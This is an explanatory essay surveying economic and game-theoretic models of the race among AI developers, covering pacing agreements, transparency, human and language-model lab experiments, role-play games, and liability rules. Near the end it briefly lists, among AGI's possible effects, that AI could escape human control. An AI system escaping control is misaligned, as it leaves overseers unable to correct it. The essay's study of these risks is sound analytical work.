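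### Hidden capabilities

Between the two cutoffs, the threat of retaliation can sustain pacing. Each firm keeps to the agreed speed as long as the other does, and races forever if it sees the other exceed it. But developers finish models well before they release them, so a rival may not notice a breach for months.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly develops at full speed gets (1 − g)L ahead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race, but it can't go faster than the cheater, so it never closes the gap. The cheater keeps its higher profits until a disaster occurs.

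The last column of the table gives the longest lag at which pacing survives. When the hazard is 0.12, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so it breaks down if firms can hide progress for more than about eight months. When the hazard is 0.2, firms have more to lose from a race, so pacing can survive a lag of more than three years. These numbers depend heavily on the invented growth rates, but a longer lag makes cheating more attractive whatever the growth rates are.

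Real lags may do more harm than those in the model, where an unreleased AI brings no profit and creates no risk. A real developer could use an unreleased AI to speed up its own research, so its secret lead might keep growing even after its rival began to race.

The paper suggests that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. This would shorten the lag only if rivals learned how fast the developer was progressing. A published report on whether a model was dangerous would do little to reassure them if it left out how capable the model was.

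### Trust in a rival that might never stop

In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each develop AI at full speed until they stop, and cannot restart. Risk comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from the AI they already have.

Suppose one more month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still, but carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. The firm should continue. As development goes on, the gain shrinks relative to the risk. Once another month brings a 2 percent gain and a 3 percent chance of disaster, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

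If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the gain no longer exceeds the risk. A firm that stops there leaves its rival alone at the frontier. The rival no longer has to worry about being overtaken, so it prefers to stop too. The first firm can foresee this, so it is willing to stop. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a disaster may happen before the rival responds, and racing forever can become an equilibrium.

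This reasoning assumes that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival of being "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. In one case they study, two rational firms would both be better off stopping immediately. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, both race in every equilibrium and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

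Low trust is like a p above the 40 percent threshold in the simple example, but that example has no counterpart to the intermediate range. In that range, even a precise estimate of the chance that the rival is crazy isn't enough for a firm to decide what to do, because a rational rival might also race.

More transparency can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust. If a firm will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. When both firms reason this way, stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again when detection is so fast that a firm loses almost nothing by stopping first.

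In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter lag never hurts. The difference probably comes from whether firms can reverse their decisions. If its rival carries on, a firm that has only slowed down can speed up again, but one that has stopped for good suffers badly. The later model seems closer to what Amodei has proposed, because a developer that pauses training can usually resume it. The earlier model would better fit a developer that dismissed its researchers and sold its chips.

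### Knowing how capable rivals are

A developer may know how fast its rival is going without knowing how good the rival's AI is. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities makes a race safer until decisiveness reaches about 6. They measure decisiveness differently from the contest models above: a team with a lead of d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−6d)).

In the example, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives a 95 percent chance. Capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and enmity is 0.9.

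When capabilities are secret, the danger comes from teams that know they are weak and cut safety in case their rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, where a small cut in safety makes a team much more likely to win if decisiveness is high, but helps much less if it is low. So as decisiveness falls, teams in a close public race become careful much faster than teams that can't see each other's capabilities.

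Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States thought it was behind and built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. On this account, the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had been able to prove that the United States had a large lead.

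The case is not very convincing. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. It also raced after the 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite, which publicly demonstrated what Soviet rockets could do. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute that response to how close the two countries were in the space race. If an analyst can decide afterwards whether a gap was large or small, the model fits either response.

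Transparency can help AI developers who are trying to coordinate their pace, because seeing each other's unreleased models makes cheating easier to catch. But if they are in a highly decisive race, the same information may show them that they are nearly tied and lead them to cut safety. An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by reporting only whether each developer had kept to an agreed limit.

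### Races in the laboratory

Experimenters can fix the payoffs of a small race and see whether players respond to each other, though they can't change what OpenAI and Google believe about each other and observe the result. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online played the game of Safe and Unsafe development described earlier. The main analysis covers 338 of them.

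A Safe choice moved a player one step forward and an Unsafe choice one and a half. An Unsafe choice also paid 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half that in a tie. A setback could wipe out a winner's earnings. The maximum risk of one was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the full risk, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half. Losers faced no risk.

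If we assume for simplicity that players either always play Safe or always play Unsafe, the payoffs give a threshold for each group. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, two Safe players can each expect 59 units. An Unsafe player facing a Safe rival expects about 49, so a is −10. Against an Unsafe rival, a player expects about 27 units from playing Unsafe and about 5 from playing Safe, so b is 22. Playing Unsafe therefore has the higher expected payoff if the rival is more than 32 percent likely to be Unsafe.

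| Maximum risk | a | b | Unsafe play pays if the chance of an Unsafe rival is | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 56 | any | 64% |
| 60% | −10 | 22 | above 32% | 56% |
| 90% | −47 | 1 | above 97% | 56% |

Players behaved almost identically when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, although by this reasoning they should have been much more careful at 90. That prediction was one of the hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting any data. The 10 percent group, added later, did choose Unsafe more often, so incentives had some effect, but it was much smaller than expected from the payoffs.

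The result is less strange because players had options that the table leaves out. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds adds only a 10 percent risk of a setback. A player who expects to lose can also choose Unsafe freely, because setbacks affect only winners.

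Still, these options don't explain why the two groups behaved alike. *Humans Are More Diverse* also reports a simulation in which players copy whichever of four simple strategies earns the most. It predicts Unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk. To match what people did, the researchers had to assume that players copied success only weakly and often chose at random.

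#### How players responded to their rivals

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds of switching to Unsafe by 1.9, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 66 percent. Players may have been updating their beliefs about the rival from its behaviour, but a wish to retaliate would produce the same pattern.

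The researchers found this pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed. Their preregistered statistical method, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 1.3. If rivals' choices had no effect, a result at least that strong would occur about 6 percent of the time.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, a player who was behind was somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for players' first choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, as expected in a game where Unsafe is faster.

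Players' appetite for risk did not predict how they played. The researchers waited until after the race to ask players, in a free-text survey, what they had expected of their rivals, so the experiment can't show whether people switch at a threshold such as 32 percent.

Small stakes limit what we can learn about developers from the experiment. An Unsafe choice earned a player an extra 2.8 pence in the round, and a setback cost a winner little more than £2. People may follow a hunch for such sums when they would calculate carefully for billions. Each player also bore only their own risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt careful developers along with reckless ones. But the experiment still shows that people with identical payoffs behave very differently, and that their rivals' choices can help predict what they do.

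### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tests seven language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54 percent, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

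A model can match the human average and still play differently from people. The researchers sorted the games by 11 common patterns of play and found human games in every one. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95 percent of its games, and the two Claude models almost always followed one of two patterns that begin with both players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was close to the human one, played about half its games in ways that fit none of the 11 patterns.

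Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more strongly than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the maximum risk was 90 percent. This is close to the recommended strategy in the table above for a player who isn't sure about its rival. People's choices depended much less on the payoffs and more on what the rival had just done.

These results don't show what the models believe about rivals. Telling models to play an executive with a large appetite for risk instead of a small one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models also may not have understood the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but got expected payoffs right only 17 percent of the time, and the researchers did not give that test to the seven models they compared.

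The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily as players were added, which counts against the idea that more rivals always make a player less trusting. But adding players also changes the payoffs in this game, so the comparison is not a clean test.

### Role-playing the race

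In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams represent governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that are trying to build transformative AI. Unlike players in laboratory experiments, they can negotiate, spy on each other and lie about their plans. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

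The companies generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams rarely managed to cooperate unless a government imposed it, for example by nationalising companies or forming a partnership with them. Even teams that had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

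This kind of deception weakens the effect of promises on beliefs. If a developer that plans to race is just as likely to promise restraint as one that plans to hold back, a rival learns nothing from the promise, and p doesn't change. A promise can lower p only if making or keeping it would be harder for a racer than for a developer that plans to hold back, for instance because inspectors would visit.

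Theft of rivals' model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games. A spy can reveal that a rival has broken an agreement, which would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a thief also gains the rival's capability, so a developer that fears theft has good reason to hide its progress even if it is keeping the agreement.

These games are poor evidence of how often real developers would race or cheat. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The findings come from interviews in which its three senior facilitators recalled past games, not from a count of what players did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes almost always required coordination, but the game's rules may partly explain this.

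Role-play is more useful for showing how an agreement might fail. Players invent moves that a two-choice model leaves out, such as praising safety in public while neglecting it in private, and a negotiator could plan for these before writing an agreement. It is harder to judge how often real developers would make the same moves. A player who deceives a rival loses nothing after the game, whereas a real developer could lose staff, customers or a future agreement. But a real developer might also gain billions by cheating, which no player can.

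## How the risk of catastrophe changes the incentive to race

In several models of the race, including the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms may race even though a disaster would ruin them all. A developer that causes a catastrophe could lose everything it owns, which gives it a reason to be careful. But slowing down on its own reduces the risk only a little, because its rivals' AI remains as dangerous as before, and most of the benefit of its restraint goes to other people.

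Suppose three developers each have $1 trillion at stake. By speeding up, one of them can earn an extra $15 billion but adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. The expected loss is $30 billion, but only $10 billion of it falls on the developer that speeds up, so it goes ahead. The other $20 billion is a hazard externality, the part of the risk that the developer ignores because it falls on others. Harm to people outside the industry would make the externality larger.

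### What a month of delay has to buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, calculates how much safety a firm must gain from a month of delay for the delay to be worthwhile. It models firms during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Finishing early improves a firm's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any firm leaves all of them with nothing.

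Suppose three firms are each worth $500 billion if they survive the takeoff, and the winner gets a further $1.5 trillion. When they are level, each has an expected value of $1 trillion. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month before both rivals raises a firm's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent, which is worth $25 billion, or 2.5 percent of its expected value. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent. A month's delay therefore costs the firm 2.75 percent of its expected value.

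In return, the delay makes a catastrophe less likely, because safety research has longer to catch up. Let V be the fall in total hazard over the takeoff period if all N firms take another month. A firm that delays alone brings about only V/N, so it accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

or, multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The symbols on the right are:

- r, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25 percent
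- κ, the value of a head start: each month ahead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, and κ is 0.075, so a year ahead multiplies them by about 2.5
- π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is 0.5 here ($1.5 trillion out of $3 trillion)

With three firms, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month. If one rule bound every firm, they would all delay together and none would fall behind. Hazard would fall by the full V, and the firms would accept any delay for which V was at least r, or 0.25 percent. Racing firms therefore need 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay. Of the 8-point difference, 0.5 points come from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

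If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. In the baseline, racing firms choose a speed at which this probability is 75 percent. If all three firms delayed by another month, it would fall to about 73 percent. If only one firm did, it would fall to 74.3 percent, which is not quite enough to make up for what that firm would lose.

Doubling every dollar figure in this example would not change the firms' choices, because they compare percentages. In the simple contest described earlier, firms paid for effort in dollars, so doubling the prize gap doubled their spending. Here they instead risk everything they expect to have, and that grows along with the payoffs. Their choices depend on how large the prize is compared with what a firm would have without it. With a prize of $500 billion instead of $1.5 trillion, the firms would put 8 percent of their computing into capability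 research instead of 50 percent. With a prize of $4.5 trillion, they would put in 95 percent, the most that the model allows.

### From 18 months to 69

To convert these hurdles into speeds, Gan models how delay affects danger. In the model, installed computing doubles every six months regardless of what the firms do, and better AI makes research faster. Firms spend 5 percent of their computing on safety, and a year of safety research at that rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 percent. A slower takeoff allows more safety research but also prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous, so delay reduces the risk only if the extra research lowers it by more than the longer exposure raises it.

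| | Required fall in hazard per month of delay | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing firms | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing firms that count their rivals' losses as their own | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate firms with no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

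The common rule would leave almost none of the firms' computing for capability research. They would still build AGI in under six years, because by then their computing would have grown almost 3,000-fold. A milder rule that delayed AGI by no more than a year would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest, rather than from the hazard externality, depends on which of the two Gan removes first, and there is no good reason to prefer either order. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A firm that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes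 gives every gain from speed, including the gain from beating its rivals, three times the weight it should have.

A more serious limitation is that Gan assumed the firms spend half their computing on capability research, then set κ, the strength of the contest, to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that a contest is what makes real developers race. The results are also sensitive to κ. With κ half as large, the takeoff would last 29 months and carry a 49 percent risk, while with κ twice as large, it would last less than 15 months and carry an 81 percent risk.

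The assumed research share is at least plausible. Anthropic spent about 80 percent of its computing budget on research in the first half of 2026. However, that figure includes safety research, and the takeoff period as Gan defines it may not have begun.

The 75 percent risk is shakier because, like the 18-month takeoff, it is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan tries 25 percent instead, racing firms require the hazard to fall by only 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the fall that the common rule requires. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second.

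Below a risk of about 12 percent, competition for a prize is no longer needed to explain why firms move fast. At 10 percent, another month of delay would reduce the risk so little that firms would spend more than half their computing on capability research even with no prize, because they would want the benefits sooner and would ignore most of the harm to others. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though a full-speed takeoff, which those estimates don't assume, should be more dangerous. If developers privately think the risk is that low, their speed alone is poor evidence that they are racing each other.

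Making AI development safer does not remove the incentive to race. If every firm raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing firms would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. If the firms also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. This is why Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised safety audits, won't change the pace of the race.

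### Adding firms

In Gan's baseline model, an extra firm makes every firm race harder, because each has a smaller share of the total harm to worry about and one more rival to take the prize from.

| Firms | Required fall in hazard per month | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Required fall if each firm brings its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
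| 3 | 8.25% | 50% | 75% | 8.25% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |

The first three columns of results are based on the odd assumption that four firms together are no more dangerous than three going at the same speed. In the last column, each new firm adds as much hazard as each existing one. A fourth firm then makes the others slightly less keen to race, because the same prize is a smaller part of what each can expect. But total risk still rises with every firm added, from one to five, because more AIs could go wrong.

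*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, each developer chooses how much to restrict its AI. Fewer restrictions make the AI more powerful, which helps its developer win, but nobody knows how powerful an AI can get before it causes a catastrophe. The risk depends only on the most powerful AI, because if that one is safe, so are the others.

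Developers in this model all end up with the same level of restrictions. Anyone who is more careful than the most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making the world any safer. For a level to be stable, a further 1 percent of power must reduce everyone's chance of survival by at least

α · (N − 1)/N² · v/(1 + v/N) percent,

where α is decisiveness and v is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, as judged by the developer that most wants to win. The preferences of the more cautious developers drop out altogether.

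If v is 0.1 and α is 1, two developers can settle at a level where another 1 percent of power would remove about 0.024 percent of the chance of survival. The figure is 0.018 percent for four developers and 0.009 percent for ten. Developers can be more cautious when they have more rivals, and two is the worst number, because a slightly more powerful AI is less likely to change who wins in a larger field. But greater decisiveness (a higher α) can easily outweigh this effect. With α at 10, two developers don't settle until the loss reaches 0.24 percent, and if α is high enough they drop all restrictions, however little they value winning.

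Which model is more accurate depends on where the danger comes from. If AI above a certain power is dangerous no matter who builds it, only the most powerful AI matters, as Polborn assumes. If each developer could lose control of its own AI through its own mistakes, the risks add up, as in Gan's model. Real AI risk probably comes from both sources, so we can't be sure that a merger between two developers would make the race safer.

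### One firm that slows down

One firm acting carefully on its own reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that binds every firm. When one of the three firms in Gan's baseline cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of computing, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve.

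When one firm slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. They now have a better chance of winning the prize, so they would lose more in a catastrophe and have more reason to be careful. But they are also in a closer contest with each other, so a head start is worth more to them. For small changes in speed, the first effect is stronger in a three-firm race only if the prize is worth more than three times what each firm would have without it. With four firms, the threshold is eight times. Below these thresholds, a small slowdown by one firm makes its rivals speed up.

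Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more optimistic. In their model, if one firm credibly commits to safety, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. The commitment can leave every firm better off, including the one that makes it. However, the firm must be unable to back out, and Gan's result suggests that the rivals' response also depends on how large the prize is.

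### Open source

In Gan's model, publishing everything would slow the race to the pace of the common rule. This contrasts with the more common worry that open source speeds up AI by spreading knowledge.

If every firm published its findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier, so speed would no longer help a firm win the prize. That alone would cut capability research to 0.33 percent of computing. The hazard externality would disappear too. A firm that did more research would add as much danger as before, but it would bring AGI forward by only a third as much, because its work would be a third of the effort behind the shared frontier. The firm would get a third of the benefit and bear a third of the harm, the same balance as under the common rule for the whole industry.

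Real publication would be much slower and less complete than this. A firm that waited four months to publish would have a four-month head start, which multiplies its odds of beating each rival by about 1.35. Firms could also keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The model includes only the danger that developers lose control of their AI, and omits the danger that people use published methods to do harm on purpose. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why firms race than for arguing that they should publish everything.

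### Racing towards a loss

In the cases discussed so far, all the firms expect to gain from AGI, even if they go too fast. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described earlier, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

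For example, if an industry's 100 researchers are split evenly between two firms, each firm might assign 20 to speed and 30 to safety. If they are split evenly among four firms, each might assign 15 to speed and 10 to safety. The total number working on speed rises from 40 to 60, so AGI arrives sooner. The winning firm has 10 safety researchers instead of 30, so its AGI is also more likely to be disastrous.

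As the number of firms grows, the risk of catastrophe may become so high that AGI has a negative expected payoff for the firm that builds it. The table below uses invented risks. A firm gets 10 if it builds a safe AGI first and 0 if a rival does, and every firm gets −30 in a catastrophe.

| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value of getting there first | Expected value if a rival does | Difference |
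|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 4 | −4.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.2 | −6.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 31% | −2.4 | −9.3 | 6.9 |

In this example, the critical number of firms is three. With a fourth, each firm would rather AGI did not exist, but finishing first is still much better than finishing second. When the risk roughly doubles, from 15 to 31 percent, the advantage of winning falls by less than a fifth. A firm suffers the catastrophe whether it wins or loses, so the danger reduces its incentive to win only by lowering the chance that the winner keeps the prize.

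Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above. A plausible reason is that firms with something to gain from AGI will spend part of any extra money on protecting that gain, while firms that are only trying to avoid second place will spend it on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer when there are many firms and more dangerous when there are few. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

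We don't know whether developers expect AGI to be good or bad for them overall. That depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be compared with winning. With the payoffs above, AGI has a negative expected value if the risk is over 25 percent. For a developer that considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10 percent. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. If they also consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, they may already be racing to build something they expect to be bad for them.

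### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning to its limit. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The AGI is worth W and is safe with probability q. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. Deployment costs the leader I, and the follower gets a share S of the AGI's value. The expected payoffs are

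leader: (1 − S)qW − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqW − (1 − q)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines. When a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead or follow, it cancels out and leaves

(1 − 2S)qW − I.

A player that expects its rival to deploy will go first if leading has a higher expected payoff than following, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Suppose an AGI has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 10 to the leader and nothing to the follower. If it is not, each player loses 20. Deploying it also reduces the leader's payoff by 1 in either case. The leader then expects −6 and the follower −10, so each player wants to lead. If the catastrophe made each player lose 200 instead, the leader would expect −96 and the follower −100, and leading would still be better by 4.

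With these numbers and ruin at 20, the players deploy once AGI is worth more than 2, although the leader doesn't break even until it is worth 22. Tan calls the range from 2 to 22 the suicide region, and a larger catastrophe widens it. With ruin at 200, the leader wouldn't break even until AGI was worth 202, but would still deploy at anything above 2.

Players could still deploy AGI at a loss even if the follower received a fairly large share of its value. OpenAI accounts for about 38 percent of its and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue. If the follower got that share of AGI's value, players would deploy when AGI was worth about 8.3, although the leader would break even only at about 35.5. The follower's share would have to be almost 48 percent for players to wait as long as would be best for both together.

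### What happens if the developer waits

The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it doesn't deploy. Tan assumes that the rival will then deploy an equally dangerous AGI. Waiting makes nobody safer, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue. Because only attacking brings ruin in that case, the prospect of a worse war is a stronger deterrent.

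But a rival might wait too. Suppose that if the developer holds back, the rival deploys with probability p. If the rival also holds back, neither ever deploys and both get nothing. In the example with ruin at 20, waiting is worth −10p and deploying is worth −6, so the developer should wait if p is below 60 percent. With ruin at 200, that threshold rises to 96 percent. A larger catastrophe now greatly strengthens the case for waiting, because even a small chance of avoiding it is worth a lot.

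*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same point to argue that a treaty could work. If neither side builds, each gets nothing. A side that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − P and loses D with probability P, so it prefers to hold back if P is greater than

W/(W + D).

A side that trusts its rival to stop does better by stopping too if the risk of catastrophe from racing is above a threshold. That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad losing would be doesn't affect the threshold, because such a side isn't worried about losing.

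This is also the condition for AGI to have a negative expected value, apart from the cost of deployment. In the suicide region, each player would therefore rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. That makes the race a coordination game, in which reassurance can help. Tan says that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but in this region a pause could work with the same payoffs if the players could verify each other's restraint. Tan's answer to similar models is that they describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is a given. The model can't show whether real developers see their situation that way, because that depends on their beliefs about their rivals.

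The threshold also depends on how bad doom is compared with winning. One reader of the essay objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If that leader thinks winning is as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

Tan's result also holds only if a developer's own delay does nothing to make AGI safer. In Gan's model, each of the three firms is responsible for a third of the hazard and can reduce its share by slowing down. Ruin then gets a third of its full weight in each firm's decision, so the risk deters the firm too little, but more than if it canceled out completely.

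The model also assumes that the players are equally safe. If the developer's AGI is instead safe with probability q₁ and its rival's with probability q₂, the developer gains an extra D(q₁ − q₂) from leading, where D is the loss from ruin. Suppose the developer thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. The extra gain is 2 if D is 20, and 20 if D is 200, so fear of catastrophe makes this developer race harder. A developer that thought its rival was safer would have the opposite incentive, but few people start AI companies believing that their competitors are more careful.

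Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. Players would learn that D is larger than they thought, but this wouldn't change their decisions because D cancels out. They would probably also learn that AGI is less likely to be safe, which would make them more reluctant to deploy it. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, the value at which players deploy AGI would rise from 2 to 4. That would still be far below the break-even value, which would rise from 22 to 64.

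The American atomic bomb project offers a little evidence of how people make such decisions. In 1942, its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, but they also feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By Tan's logic, the size of the catastrophe should not have mattered if a German bomb carried the same risk. But Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, initially thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, as Polborn recounts. Compton later said that the project should stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", so it is hard to know whether Compton would have stopped.

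### Making the developer pay

Liability could restore the deterrent by giving the developer a loss that its rival doesn't share. In Tan's model, a regulator charges the leader an extra amount, X, if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. Because the follower never pays X, it doesn't cancel. When the follower gets nothing, the leader deploys only if AGI is worth more than

(I + (1 − q)X)/q.

If ruin means a loss of 20 for each player, a liability of 20 raises the threshold from 2 to 22, the value at which the leader would break even without liability. A planner who cared about both players would wait until AGI was worth 42, because their combined loss from ruin would be 40. To raise the threshold to 42, the liability has to be 40, twice each player's loss (2D). Tan calls this the double liability rule. It counts only the two players' losses, so liability that covered everyone harmed would have to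 be far higher.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it causes, and after a true catastrophe there might be no court to make it pay. Tan therefore wants developers to put up money before they deploy an AGI, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

This kind of deposit could be smaller than the formula suggests, because the formula multiplies X by the chance that AGI is unsafe, while a developer that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose the deposit. In the example, a deposit of 20 would have the same effect as a liability of 40, but it would still be enormous. If the units are trillions of dollars, a deposit of $100 billion would raise the threshold only from 2 to 2.2. The scheme would also need evaluators who could tell whether an AGI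 was safe, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Liability is more practical for disasters that companies could survive. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each deploy an AI system immediately or test it first. An unsafe system harms society, and the firm that deployed it pays for part of the harm. A firm that waits doesn't pay for its rival's disaster, so the risk gives each firm a reason to wait. When the risk is moderate, the firms may still rush to deploy to win customers. When it is higher, each may wait to learn from the other's experience. When it is very high, neither deploys immediately, whether or not they compete.

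Making a firm pay for all the harm its system causes can be a mistake, because the firm doesn't receive all the benefits. Suppose a safe system would earn its developer 10 and benefit customers by another 20, while an unsafe one would cause 90 of harm. Society should want the system deployed if the chance that it is unsafe is below 25 percent. A developer liable for the whole 90 would deploy it only if that chance was below 10 percent. A developer liable for 30 would make the same choice as society, because it would bear a third of the harm and receive a third of the benefit.

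Even well-designed liability would not end the race. It can align the firms' collective interest with society's, but each firm would still gain customers by deploying before the other. Choi and colleagues therefore think that governments may also have to reduce the advantages of going first or restrict early deployment directly, as the EU's AI Act does for some uses. Both remedies depend on the government not wanting early deployment itself.

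## What governments stand to gain from competing

A government may want early deployment for reasons beyond developers' profits. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. AGI could speed up a country's economic growth, increase its influence over the information people see worldwide and give it new military capabilities. It could also escape human control or disrupt politics at home and abroad.

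A state that loses the race to build AGI may fear that the winner will dominate it, whereas a company that loses may still sell the second-best model, and its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

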